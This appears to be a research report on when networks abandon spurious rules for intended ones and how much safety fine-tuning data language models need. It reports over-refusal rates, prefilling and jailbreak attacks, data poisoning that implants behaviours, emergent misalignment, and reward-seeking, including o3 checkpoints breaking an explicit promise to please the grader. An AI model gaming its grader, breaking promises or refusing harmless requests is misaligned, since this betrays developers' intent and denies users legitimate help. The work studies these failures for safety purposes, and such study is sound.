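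Larger language models still learn accidental patterns from their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had the same supervised post-training data, the example answers that teach a pretrained model to act as an assistant. They all clearly learned to leave out the usual introductory sentence before code when a request contained the words "Write a Python function", and to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest version followed such patterns most consistently.

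*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on facts about individuals, with spurious correlations of varying strength. It then fine-tuned the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had no information on. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models gave this answer when they should have, and larger models did no better. Neither this experiment nor the comparison of Tülu models varied the number of disambiguating examples, so they don't show how many a larger model would need.

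More pretraining can help, but the improvement is not steady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) of the open language model OLMo3. In one test, the prompt contains 32 simple sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32 examples fit both the intended rule, which is to do the arithmetic, and a spurious rule, which is to add one to the previous answer. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these tests right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

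Wen and colleagues found similar reversals in tests that set a common misconception against the truth, or an intuitive answer to a puzzle against the correct one, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The training text was in random order, so a planned change in the mix can't explain the reversals. Larger models followed the intended rule more often. On a letter-counting test with repeated answers, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

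The reversals also appeared when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. This measure can still exaggerate a modest change when the rules are closely matched. If the log-odds between two answers move from +3 to −3 nats, the difference in probability falls from 0.91 to −0.91. Plotting the log-odds would show whether the underlying change is equally abrupt.

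Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for the two rules compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which circuit dominates. In a preliminary test, they continued pretraining on text that had favoured one of the rules in the original run. The model then kept to that rule, whereas with randomly chosen text it continued to switch between the two. A single training step barely changed the answers, so the switches must build up over many steps.

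These results complicate the finding that models with more pretraining need fewer disambiguating examples. The first and last of the three OLMo3 checkpoints are 40 billion tokens apart, which is roughly the size of RoBERTa-base's whole pretraining set. Warstadt and colleagues tested each model at only one point in pretraining, and a somewhat earlier or later checkpoint might have needed a different number of disambiguating sentences.

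The choice of checkpoint also affects how a model responds to safety training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion. They fine-tuned both on the same kind of mix, with 1,000 safety examples among 50,000, then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%, despite 400 billion more tokens of pretraining.

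## Does gradient training make the switch when theory says it should?

The theories of the perceptron, attention and Bayesian learning predict which solution is best or most probable for a given dataset. Gradient training starts from one set of weights and changes them a little at a time, so it can fail to reach that solution. Sometimes no known efficient algorithm can find it without more data. In other cases gradient training can find it, but first learns a spurious rule that slows the learning of the intended one.

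### Enough data to identify a rule, but not to find it

In the binary perceptron, about 1.249 examples per weight are enough to determine the teacher, but generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), the efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed, finds it only above about 1.493 examples per weight. With 10,000 weights, these thresholds are about 12,490 and 14,930 examples. Between them, checking all 2^10,000 possible students would identify the teacher, but no computer could finish doing so.

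GAMP repeatedly uses the examples to update an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. For large networks, a formula predicts the overlap between these estimates and the teacher after each round. The overlap can stop changing only where the free energy is flat, for example at a minimum. GAMP's initial estimates contain no information about the teacher, so the overlap rises until it reaches the first flat point. Below 1.493 examples per weight, that point is the metastable solution among the wrong students. Above 1.493, the metastable solution disappears, and the overlap rises to 1.

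Barbier and colleagues found similar gaps for other rules:

| What the label reveals | Examples per weight that identify the teacher | Examples per weight that GAMP needs |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of the weighted sum (binary weights) | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Whether the weighted sum is close to zero (binary weights) | 1 | 1.566 |
| The size of the weighted sum but not its sign (continuous weights) | 1 | 1.128 |

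The gap can be much wider. If only 5% of the weights in the last problem are non-zero, 0.05 examples per weight are enough in principle, but GAMP does no better than chance with fewer than 0.5.

Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that beats GAMP inside these gaps, and they lean towards conjecturing that none exists. But some problems have no gap. For example, if some of the perceptron's weights are exactly zero and the rest have a bell-shaped distribution, GAMP reaches the lowest possible error at every sample ratio, and ordinary logistic regression comes very close.

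The size of a gap also depends on which algorithms one considers. A parity rule, for example, multiplies some of N inputs, each +1 or −1. Gradient training is very slow to find a rule that multiplies many inputs, but if the labels are clean, solving a set of linear equations finds it from slightly more than N examples.

The binary perceptron's teacher is probably hard to find because the data rule out its near-copies early, leaving no good solutions nearby to guide a search. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) cites a conjecture that such isolated solutions are hard for algorithms to find. It also describes perceptrons for which solutions exist but the best known efficient algorithms fail to find them.

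### Ordinary gradient descent can need far more data

GAMP uses exact knowledge of how the teacher produces its labels, which ordinary training lacks. When Barbier and colleagues trained a standard network with two hidden layers on the "close to zero" rule, it learned only an approximation of the rule, and even that took considerably more examples and many more iterations than GAMP needed.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated how much data gradient descent needs in a simpler problem. The label is the square of a hidden weighted sum of the input variables, so it reveals the size of the sum but not its sign. The best known algorithms begin to detect the hidden weights at 0.5 examples per input variable. A single neuron trained by gradient descent from random weights needs about 6.0, twelve times as many. This prediction agreed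 well with experiments using 1,000 to 4,000 input variables. When another algorithm supplied a good initial guess, the same neuron needed about a fifth as much data.

Squaring makes the problem hard because reversing the sign of every input leaves the label unchanged. The label therefore has no correlation with the hidden sum, and at first the gradient hardly points towards the hidden weights. Montanari and Wang prove that, with very many inputs, no fixed number of steps can learn a direction of this kind. Gradient descent first fits what it can until the gradient is small. Its next steps depend on how the loss curves. With enough data, the loss curves downwards in a direction that points towards the hidden weights, and training can follow it, but below 6.0 examples per input there is no such direction.

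Montanari and Wang proved where the downward curve appears, but their evidence that training then follows it is a heuristic argument and simulations. In one run with 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed flat, and the neuron learned the hidden weights only later, as in grokking. The delay grows as the number of examples falls toward the threshold.

Gradient descent has its own critical sample ratio, which can be far higher than the ratio at which the data are sufficient to determine the rule. In just a few steps, however, a network can learn a direction that correlates with the label, so a spurious feature with such a correlation may have a large advantage over an intended rule that depends on a combination of inputs.

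### When the spurious feature comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a spurious feature can have this advantage. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third input matches the label except in a share λ of the examples, the disambiguating ones. The remaining inputs are random. The third input predicts the label by itself, while the first two predict it only in combination.

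Very few examples are enough to identify the intended rule. Suppose there are 100 inputs, λ is 10%, and a learner considers only single inputs and products of two inputs, with either sign. That makes about 10,000 rules. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules that are unrelated to the label, and has a 10% chance of eliminating the rule that copies the third input. After 50 examples, XOR is the only rule left in more than 99% of cases.

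LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, with a new batch at each step. They proved that if d is large and disambiguating examples are rare enough, the network gets nearly all ordinary examples right and nearly all disambiguating ones wrong. This is still true after roughly d times a power of log d examples, about as many as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

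At first, the weights for both features can grow exponentially, because each step increases them in proportion to their current size. The spurious weight grows by about η(|w| + θ) per step, where η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the starting weights. The bound on the XOR weight's growth has the same form, but its θ term is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100, so the spurious feature has a large head start.

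The spurious feature then suppresses the intended one. Under the training loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. Once the network uses the third input to answer ordinary examples confidently, those examples hardly affect the weights, even though they also follow the XOR rule and would otherwise have helped the network learn it. Only the disambiguating examples still have much influence, and they are rare.

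The proof requires very small starting weights, batches of more than d examples, and a share λ that shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. A share of 1/(log d)², which is about 1.2% for 10,000 inputs, meets the last condition. At that share, the total number of disambiguating examples still grows without limit as d increases, while an ideal learner with only these two rules and clean labels would need only one such example. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for d or cover what happens if training continues.

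### How long does the delay last?

When disambiguating examples are more common, the network can eventually learn the intended rule. In simulations with 100 inputs, LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the spurious weights grow and then shrink. Several units began to compute XOR around step 500, while others continued to compute the spurious feature.

A simplified calculation for a single unit shows how the delay depends on λ. The spurious weight settles where the network's confidence matches the reliability of the third input, so if λ is 10%, the network gives the spurious answer a probability of 90%. The XOR weight then grows exponentially, at a rate per step of

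η · 2λ(1−λ) · ln((1−λ)/λ)

If the learning rate is 0.05 and the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the spurious weight at these points:

| Share of disambiguating examples (λ) | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 370 |
| 1% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 11,400 |

Making disambiguating examples a hundred times rarer makes the delay about 31 times as long.

The complexity of the spurious feature also affects how quickly a network learns the intended one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on data in which both features were parity rules. They controlled how hard each feature was to learn by choosing how many inputs it multiplied. Simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the intended feature for longer, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the intended one slowed it substantially.

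The delay hardly changed as the two features agreed more often, until their agreement passed a threshold and the delay rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the spurious feature produces the stronger gradient early in training only if it agrees with the intended one often enough. Even when the features agreed on 99% of examples, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. When data was limited, however, slower learning led to worse final performance.

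Networks sometimes learn parts of the spurious and intended features at the same time, instead of learning the spurious one first. Qiu and colleagues found this when they tested "staircase" features, which a network can learn one piece at a time. Learning both at once is a problem for methods that stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as the disambiguating ones.

### More examples or more steps?

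LaBonte and Muthukumar used each example only once, as Qiu and colleagues did in their main experiments. The number of examples is then the batch size times the number of steps, so a longer run has both more data and more time to learn.

The number of examples a network has seen when it switches can therefore be a misleading measure of how much data it needed. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, 500 steps with batches of 5,000 make 2.5 million examples, or nearly 2,500 for each weight in their ten-unit network. But in the simplified calculation, the number of steps before the switch doesn't depend on the batch size, so doubling the batch size would double the number of examples.

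One version of the theorem supports this reading. It assumes extremely small starting weights, which require much larger batches. The network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR alone, and on far more examples, but it still follows the spurious feature.

Language model pretraining has the same problem, because models typically train on most of the text only once. A later checkpoint of OLMo3, for example, has trained on more text and for more steps.

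An experimenter could separate the two effects with four runs:

| Run | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| B | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| C | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| D | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose run A learns the spurious rule and run B the intended one. If run C also learns the intended rule, more steps were enough to change the rule. If run D does, more examples were enough. Neither run is a perfect control. By the tenth pass, run C may have memorised the disambiguating examples, so they no longer push it towards the intended rule. Run D's larger batches make its gradients less noisy.

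A better way to find a critical dataset size is to fix the dataset and train the network twice until it stops changing, starting once from the spurious solution and once from the intended one. If both runs end with the same rule, the data probably determine the outcome. If they end with different rules, at least one run is stuck, and comparing their final training losses, including any penalty on large weights, shows which rule is better under the training objective. Repeating this at several dataset sizes would show where the lower-loss rule changes and where training switches to the new one.

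Montanari and Wang reused a fixed dataset at every step, so their threshold of 6.0 examples per input describes an amount of data. But an experimenter who used slightly more data than the threshold and stopped training too early would overestimate the threshold.

### Can noise or longer training free a stuck network?

Noise, a high learning rate or more training might move a network out of a metastable solution. The networks that learned the intended feature despite 99% agreement are evidence that long training can work, at least when the switch is only delayed.

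Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that the noise from small batches favours the intended feature. They treat training as a game in which each example is a player whose strategy is to strengthen either the part of the network that computes the intended feature or the part that computes the spurious one. The strategy that lowers the loss more becomes more common. Nearly all examples end up with the spurious strategy if every step uses the whole dataset, but with small random batches the payoff depends on the mix of strategies in each batch, and the intended strategy wins in the long run.

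These theorems assume that the network already has a separate part for each feature and that neither part becomes too strong, so they don't show that noise helps in general. Li and colleagues also warn that if a network learns a lot about the spurious feature early on, this may be very hard to reverse.

In their experiment, networks classified handwritten digits as low or high, and the colour of the digit matched the correct class 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with batches of 128, compared with the 90% that colour alone would give. Even if every error were on a digit with a misleading colour, the two networks would still have classified about 71% and 81% of those digits correctly, so both relied mostly on shape. Small batches give a network more steps per pass over the data, which may account for part of the difference. Random noise in the images,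 unlike small batches, increased the reliance on colour.

The evidence on learning rates is more theoretical. The escape-time formula in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases* implies that doubling the learning rate would halve the logarithm of the escape time, so an escape that took a million steps would take a thousand.

Whether longer training is practical depends on what delays the switch. In the simplified XOR calculation, the network faces no barrier, and the delay grows slightly more slowly than 1/λ, so training longer works. But when the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the wide networks that Barbier and colleagues studied in 2025 quickly reached the error of the crude solution and then stalled, even though the specialized solution was already more probable. Some networks eventually escaped, but the time this took grew exponentially with the number of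 inputs. If escape took 1,000 steps with 100 inputs and a million with 200, it would take a trillion with 400. When the output weights followed a bell-shaped distribution, the tests were inconclusive.

It is therefore unclear whether large language models, whose weights are continuous, face barriers like these or only delays. A delay can also preserve the intended rule when labelling errors favour a spurious rule that is harder to learn, because training may end before the network switches.

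## What does this mean for the amount of safety data?

Developers commonly teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on a safety dataset, which pairs such requests with safe answers. If the model switches from a spurious rule to the intended one at a critical dataset size, developers need to know whether their dataset is large enough. Several groups have measured how often a model gives unsafe answers as its safety dataset grows, and they mostly found gradual improvement.

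### How measured safety improves

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of it on 600 to 1,800 harmful requests with safe answers, then tested each copy on 2,000 other requests from the same dataset. They also counted refusals on 500 harmless requests that looked risky.

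| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Most of the improvement comes before 1,000 examples. From 1,000 to 1,600, the number of unsafe answers falls only from 20 to 14, which could easily be chance.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used fewer safety examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, then tested it with prompts designed to get around safety training. The model gave unsafe answers to 51% of these prompts with 50 safety examples, 27% with 150, 14% with 250 and 7% with 1,000. When they chose the 150 examples evenly across types of harm and used only outright refusals, the rate fell from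 27% to 20%. Needless refusals became more common as the safety set grew, whereas in the table above they stay at about 12%.

In *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), safety improved log-linearly with the amount of data, meaning each doubling of the data added about the same improvement. With only 20 safe examples in each of four categories, their model was as safe as an existing safety-tuned model. But these examples trained only a router, a small component that chooses between add-on networks that had already learned from a much larger set of unsafe answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, 800 safe examples brought no improvement, with about 16% of answers rated safe, and 8,000 raised this to about 74%. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on which parts of the model the data must change.

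An average can change gradually even when the changes behind it are sudden, as with a network that learns one feature after another. If the model switched abruptly to safe answers on each of ten kinds of harmful request, with the first switch at 50 examples and the last at 500, the overall unsafe rate would fall in ten small steps. The steps would look like a smooth curve if researchers tested only a few dataset sizes, or averaged over several random selections of examples as Pham and colleagues did.

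### Why these curves don't show which rule a model learned

The intended rule is to refuse requests when answering would help someone do harm. A model could instead learn to refuse any request that sounds alarming. Both rules refuse nearly everything in an ordinary safety dataset, so a test drawn from the same dataset can't distinguish them. The examples that distinguish them are harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and harmful requests that sound innocent.

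An even cruder rule is to refuse everything. Hashemzadeh and colleagues built a version of their model from add-on networks that had learned only to refuse. Their judge rated 98% to 100% of its answers safe, although they contained almost no useful information. A measure that counts only unsafe answers would rank this model above all the others they trained.

Li and colleagues also compared safety datasets of different sizes and kinds, which gives some idea of how much disambiguating examples matter. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on two public datasets and random samples of 2,400 examples from each. TRIDENT-Edge contains only harmful requests, while WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers' own dataset has 1,200 requests of each kind. The table gives averages over several benchmarks.

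| Training set | Examples | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (harmful requests only) | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% |
| WildJailbreak (both kinds) | 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% |
| Li and colleagues' dataset (half of each kind) | 2,400 | 4.4% | 28% |

Using eight times as many examples from TRIDENT-Edge hardly changed either figure. On a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, it raised needless refusals from 35% to 40%. Changing the mix of harmful and harmless requests had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 harmful requests chosen by their own method, it refused 56% of harmless requests. When half of the 2,400 training requests were harmless, it refused 28%, although unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 4.4%.

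These results suggest that more examples of the same mix can't replace disambiguating ones. They can't show how many disambiguating examples are needed, because the smallest non-zero number of harmless requests in the experiments on the mix was 600. In the sentence experiment, the changeovers came at 10 to 100 disambiguating examples, or 0.1% to 1% of the training set. If the threshold for safety data were that low, the experiments on the mix would not have detected it.

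A low rate of unsafe answers on familiar requests also doesn't reliably predict a low rate on unfamiliar ones. With 1,200 examples of each kind, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of requests from the dataset that supplied its harmful examples. In the main comparison, a model trained on the same mix gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of one set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The training settings and the classifier that judged the answers also differed, so the prompts may explain only part of this gap.

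### Does the number of safety examples matter, or their share?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 disambiguating safety examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 and wants to expand the set to a million. The same 1,000 examples are still enough if only their number matters, but the developer needs 10,000 if their share of the set matters.

The curves above can't show whether the number of safety examples matters or their share of the training data. Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 ordinary instructions, so the number and the share rose together, from 50 examples (0.25%) to 1,000 (4.8%).

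*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of safety examples fixed at 100. It mixed them with 1,000 examples from a simulated customer and varied the share of the customer's examples that paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of test prompts when that share was 5%, 16.7% when it was 10%, and 37.5% when it was 25%.

A fixed number of safety examples is therefore not enough if the number of opposing examples grows. The log-odds formula predicts this, because each opposing example subtracts from the evidence for the intended rule. But the developer in the example above is adding ordinary data, on which the two rules agree, and the formula gives that data no weight.

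Experiments give mixed evidence on whether ordinary data is neutral. Yi and colleagues compared the directions in which different datasets push a model's weights. The push from a harmless customer dataset was almost at right angles to the push from the safety data (cosine 0.02), so neither directly undid the other. The push from an entirely harmful dataset partly opposed the push from the safety data (cosine −0.16). However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*DataRx*, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics and translation could weaken a model's safety training, especially at a high learning rate. Ordinary data can apparently erode safety over many steps even if it doesn't directly oppose the safety data at the start.

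The best evidence that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the training data comes from pretraining. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a near-constant number of documents could implant a behaviour in models of every size they tested, even though the larger models trained on much more text and the documents made up a smaller share of it. The maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the opposite, since training for longer at a low share of disambiguating levels helped little.

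The difference probably comes from the rest of the training data. An implanted behaviour may have no strong competitor, because the other documents have little to do with it. In the mazes, every ordinary level rewarded the spurious goal. Safety data is more like the mazes, since refusing anything that sounds alarming is the right answer on most ordinary safety examples. It would therefore be risky to assume that a few hundred disambiguating examples will still be enough when the dataset is much larger.

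### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour before fine-tuning, for example by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. This changes the head start in the log-odds formula, and it can also affect what the model learns from later rewards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simplified model to study how a language model's alignment before reinforcement learning shapes the result. One effect it illustrates is that behaviours that start out more likely get reinforced more.

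Training can widen one strategy's early lead over another. Suppose a model succeeds by the intended strategy on 2% of its attempts, succeeds by pleasing the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) on 1%, and fails on the rest. Both strategies earn the same reward. The simplest kind of policy-gradient training strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the model tries it and how far its reward exceeds the average. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the model uses the intended strategy on 97% of attempts and the grader-pleasing one on 2%, so the lead has grown from 2 to 1 to about 50 to 1.

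If the starting rates were reversed, grader-pleasing would end at 97%, even though both strategies earn the same rewards. A modest amount of pretraining data could therefore decide the outcome if it changed which strategy started ahead. The outcome changes steeply but continuously with the starting rates, because very small leads grow less. For example, a lead of 1.1% to 1.0% grows to only about 4 to 1 by the time failures have dropped to 1%.

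The same kind of safety data can also have different effects on models with different pretraining, as Wen and colleagues found with two checkpoints of OLMo3. A critical number measured on one pretrained model may therefore not hold for another.

### When more training strengthens the wrong rule

Some safety datasets make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 20% of harmful prompts. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered this to 7.5%, but those from BeaverTails raised it to 59%. In a separate test on mathematics problems, increasing the share of BeaverTails examples made the model even less safe. The researchers attribute this to noisy examples, which would have the same effect as labels that favour a spurious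 rule.

Selecting better examples from BeaverTails lowered the unsafe rate to 14%. The selection used only refusals of harmful requests, which alone would remove much of the noise. An earlier method that also used only refusals, spread evenly over types of harm, reached 28%. The new method went further by favouring requests where the model's own answer differed most from the safe one. A request the model already refuses provides little new evidence, just as an example on which two rules agree doesn't help distinguish them.

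Training a model on bad examples from one narrow area can also make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Arnold and Lörch reported in 2025 that this change can happen abruptly during fine-tuning. But an abrupt change within a training run does not show that there is a critical dataset size.

Reward-seeking is harder to correct with data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In this report's terms, the intended rule is to do what the developers want, and the spurious rule is to do whatever the grader rewards.

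To tell these rules apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by fine-tuning them on invented documents. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

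| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the models' average tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during the run, although the strength of the trend varied. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. This smaller change makes it less likely that later versions simply adopted any new belief more readily.

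More of the same training wouldn't fix this, as the log-odds formula shows. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both rules earn the same reward and the odds don't change. The rewards differ only when the grader makes a mistake, and those examples favour the spurious rule, just as labelling errors favour the human simulator in the diamond example. A reward-seeking model can score badly by misjudging what the grader will reward, but further training tends to correct such mistakes without making the model aim for what the developers want.

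However, reward-seeking doesn't always increase. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on OLMo3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. OLMo3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it remains unclear which features of a training run produce the effect.

The variety of training data may affect which rule a model learns. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

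Suppose a training run has 100,000 episodes, split evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only 100 if there are a thousand. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 100,000 either way, so variety increases its advantage over such tricks.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for reward-seeking to win out. The threshold is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. A model that hardly ever reasons about its grader at first could still become a reward-seeker if its training were varied enough.

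But doing what the developers want also works across environments, as long as the grader rewards it. The argument from variety therefore explains why reward-seeking might replace narrow tricks, but not why it would replace the intended rule. Similarly, in the experiments on turning statements into questions, variety made models adopt a general rule, but the type of sentence determined which one. Whether a model learns reward-seeking may depend on the head start from pretraining and how many grader errors the model can exploit.

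### An experiment that could find the threshold

To learn how much safety data a larger model needs, an experimenter would have to vary the size of the dataset, the share of disambiguating examples and the size of the model separately. The rule pair could be the one about harmful and alarming requests. Most of the training requests would be both harmful and alarming, or neither. The disambiguating ones would be harmless but alarming, or harmful but innocently worded, in equal numbers and with correct answers. The table gives the number of disambiguating examples in each training set:

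| Total examples | Share 0.01% | Share 0.1% | Share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The dataset grows down each column while the share of disambiguating examples stays fixed, and the share changes along each row while the size stays fixed. If only the number of disambiguating examples matters, the three sets with 100 of them should produce the same rule. If only the share matters, all the sets within a column should produce the same rule. The experimenter would then test more closely spaced values around the approximate point where the rule changes.

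The models should come from one family, share the same pretraining text, and differ in size by a factor of at least a hundred. If larger models also had more pretraining, either the size or the pretraining could explain a change in the critical number. Every run should continue until its training loss stops improving, since stopping after a fixed number of steps could make slow learning look like a lack of data.

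About 20 random seeds per setting would show whether the runs split into two groups or shift together. The score should be the log-odds between the two rules' answers, measured separately for each kind of disambiguating request, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests with innocent wording but badly on harmless requests with alarming wording. In a reward-seeking version of the experiment, where the training data can't supply correct disambiguating examples, the paired documents from Højmark and colleagues could provide the score.

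The experimenter should also test for hysteresis by gradually adding disambiguating examples to the training set of a model that follows the spurious rule, and gradually removing them from the training set of a model that follows the intended rule.

Different assumptions about the spurious rule's head start lead to different predictions. Suppose the smallest model has a head start of 100 bits to overcome and 10% of labels are wrong, so an ideal learner needs about 39 disambiguating examples. For a model a hundred times larger, the predictions are:

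| Head start as the model grows | Disambiguating examples needed | Width of the change, relative to that number |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 bits | 39 | The same |
| Grows in proportion to model size | 3,900 | A tenth as wide |
| Shrinks | Fewer than 39 | Wider |

If we plot the critical number against model size, both on logarithmic scales, the first prediction is a flat line, the second is a line with a slope of 1, and the third is a falling line. The pretraining result on implanted behaviours fits the flat line, though it concerned a new behaviour rather than a choice between two rules. The sentence experiment fits the falling line, but its models differed in pretraining as well as size. Li and colleagues and Pham and colleagues tested models of roughly similar size, so we can't use their curves to tell these predictions apart.

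The difference matters to a developer who keeps reusing the same safety dataset. Under the first prediction, a dataset with 1,000 disambiguating examples would be more than large enough for both models. Under the second, it would have enough for the small model but only about a quarter of the examples the large one needs, and tests on ordinary harmful requests might not reveal the shortfall.
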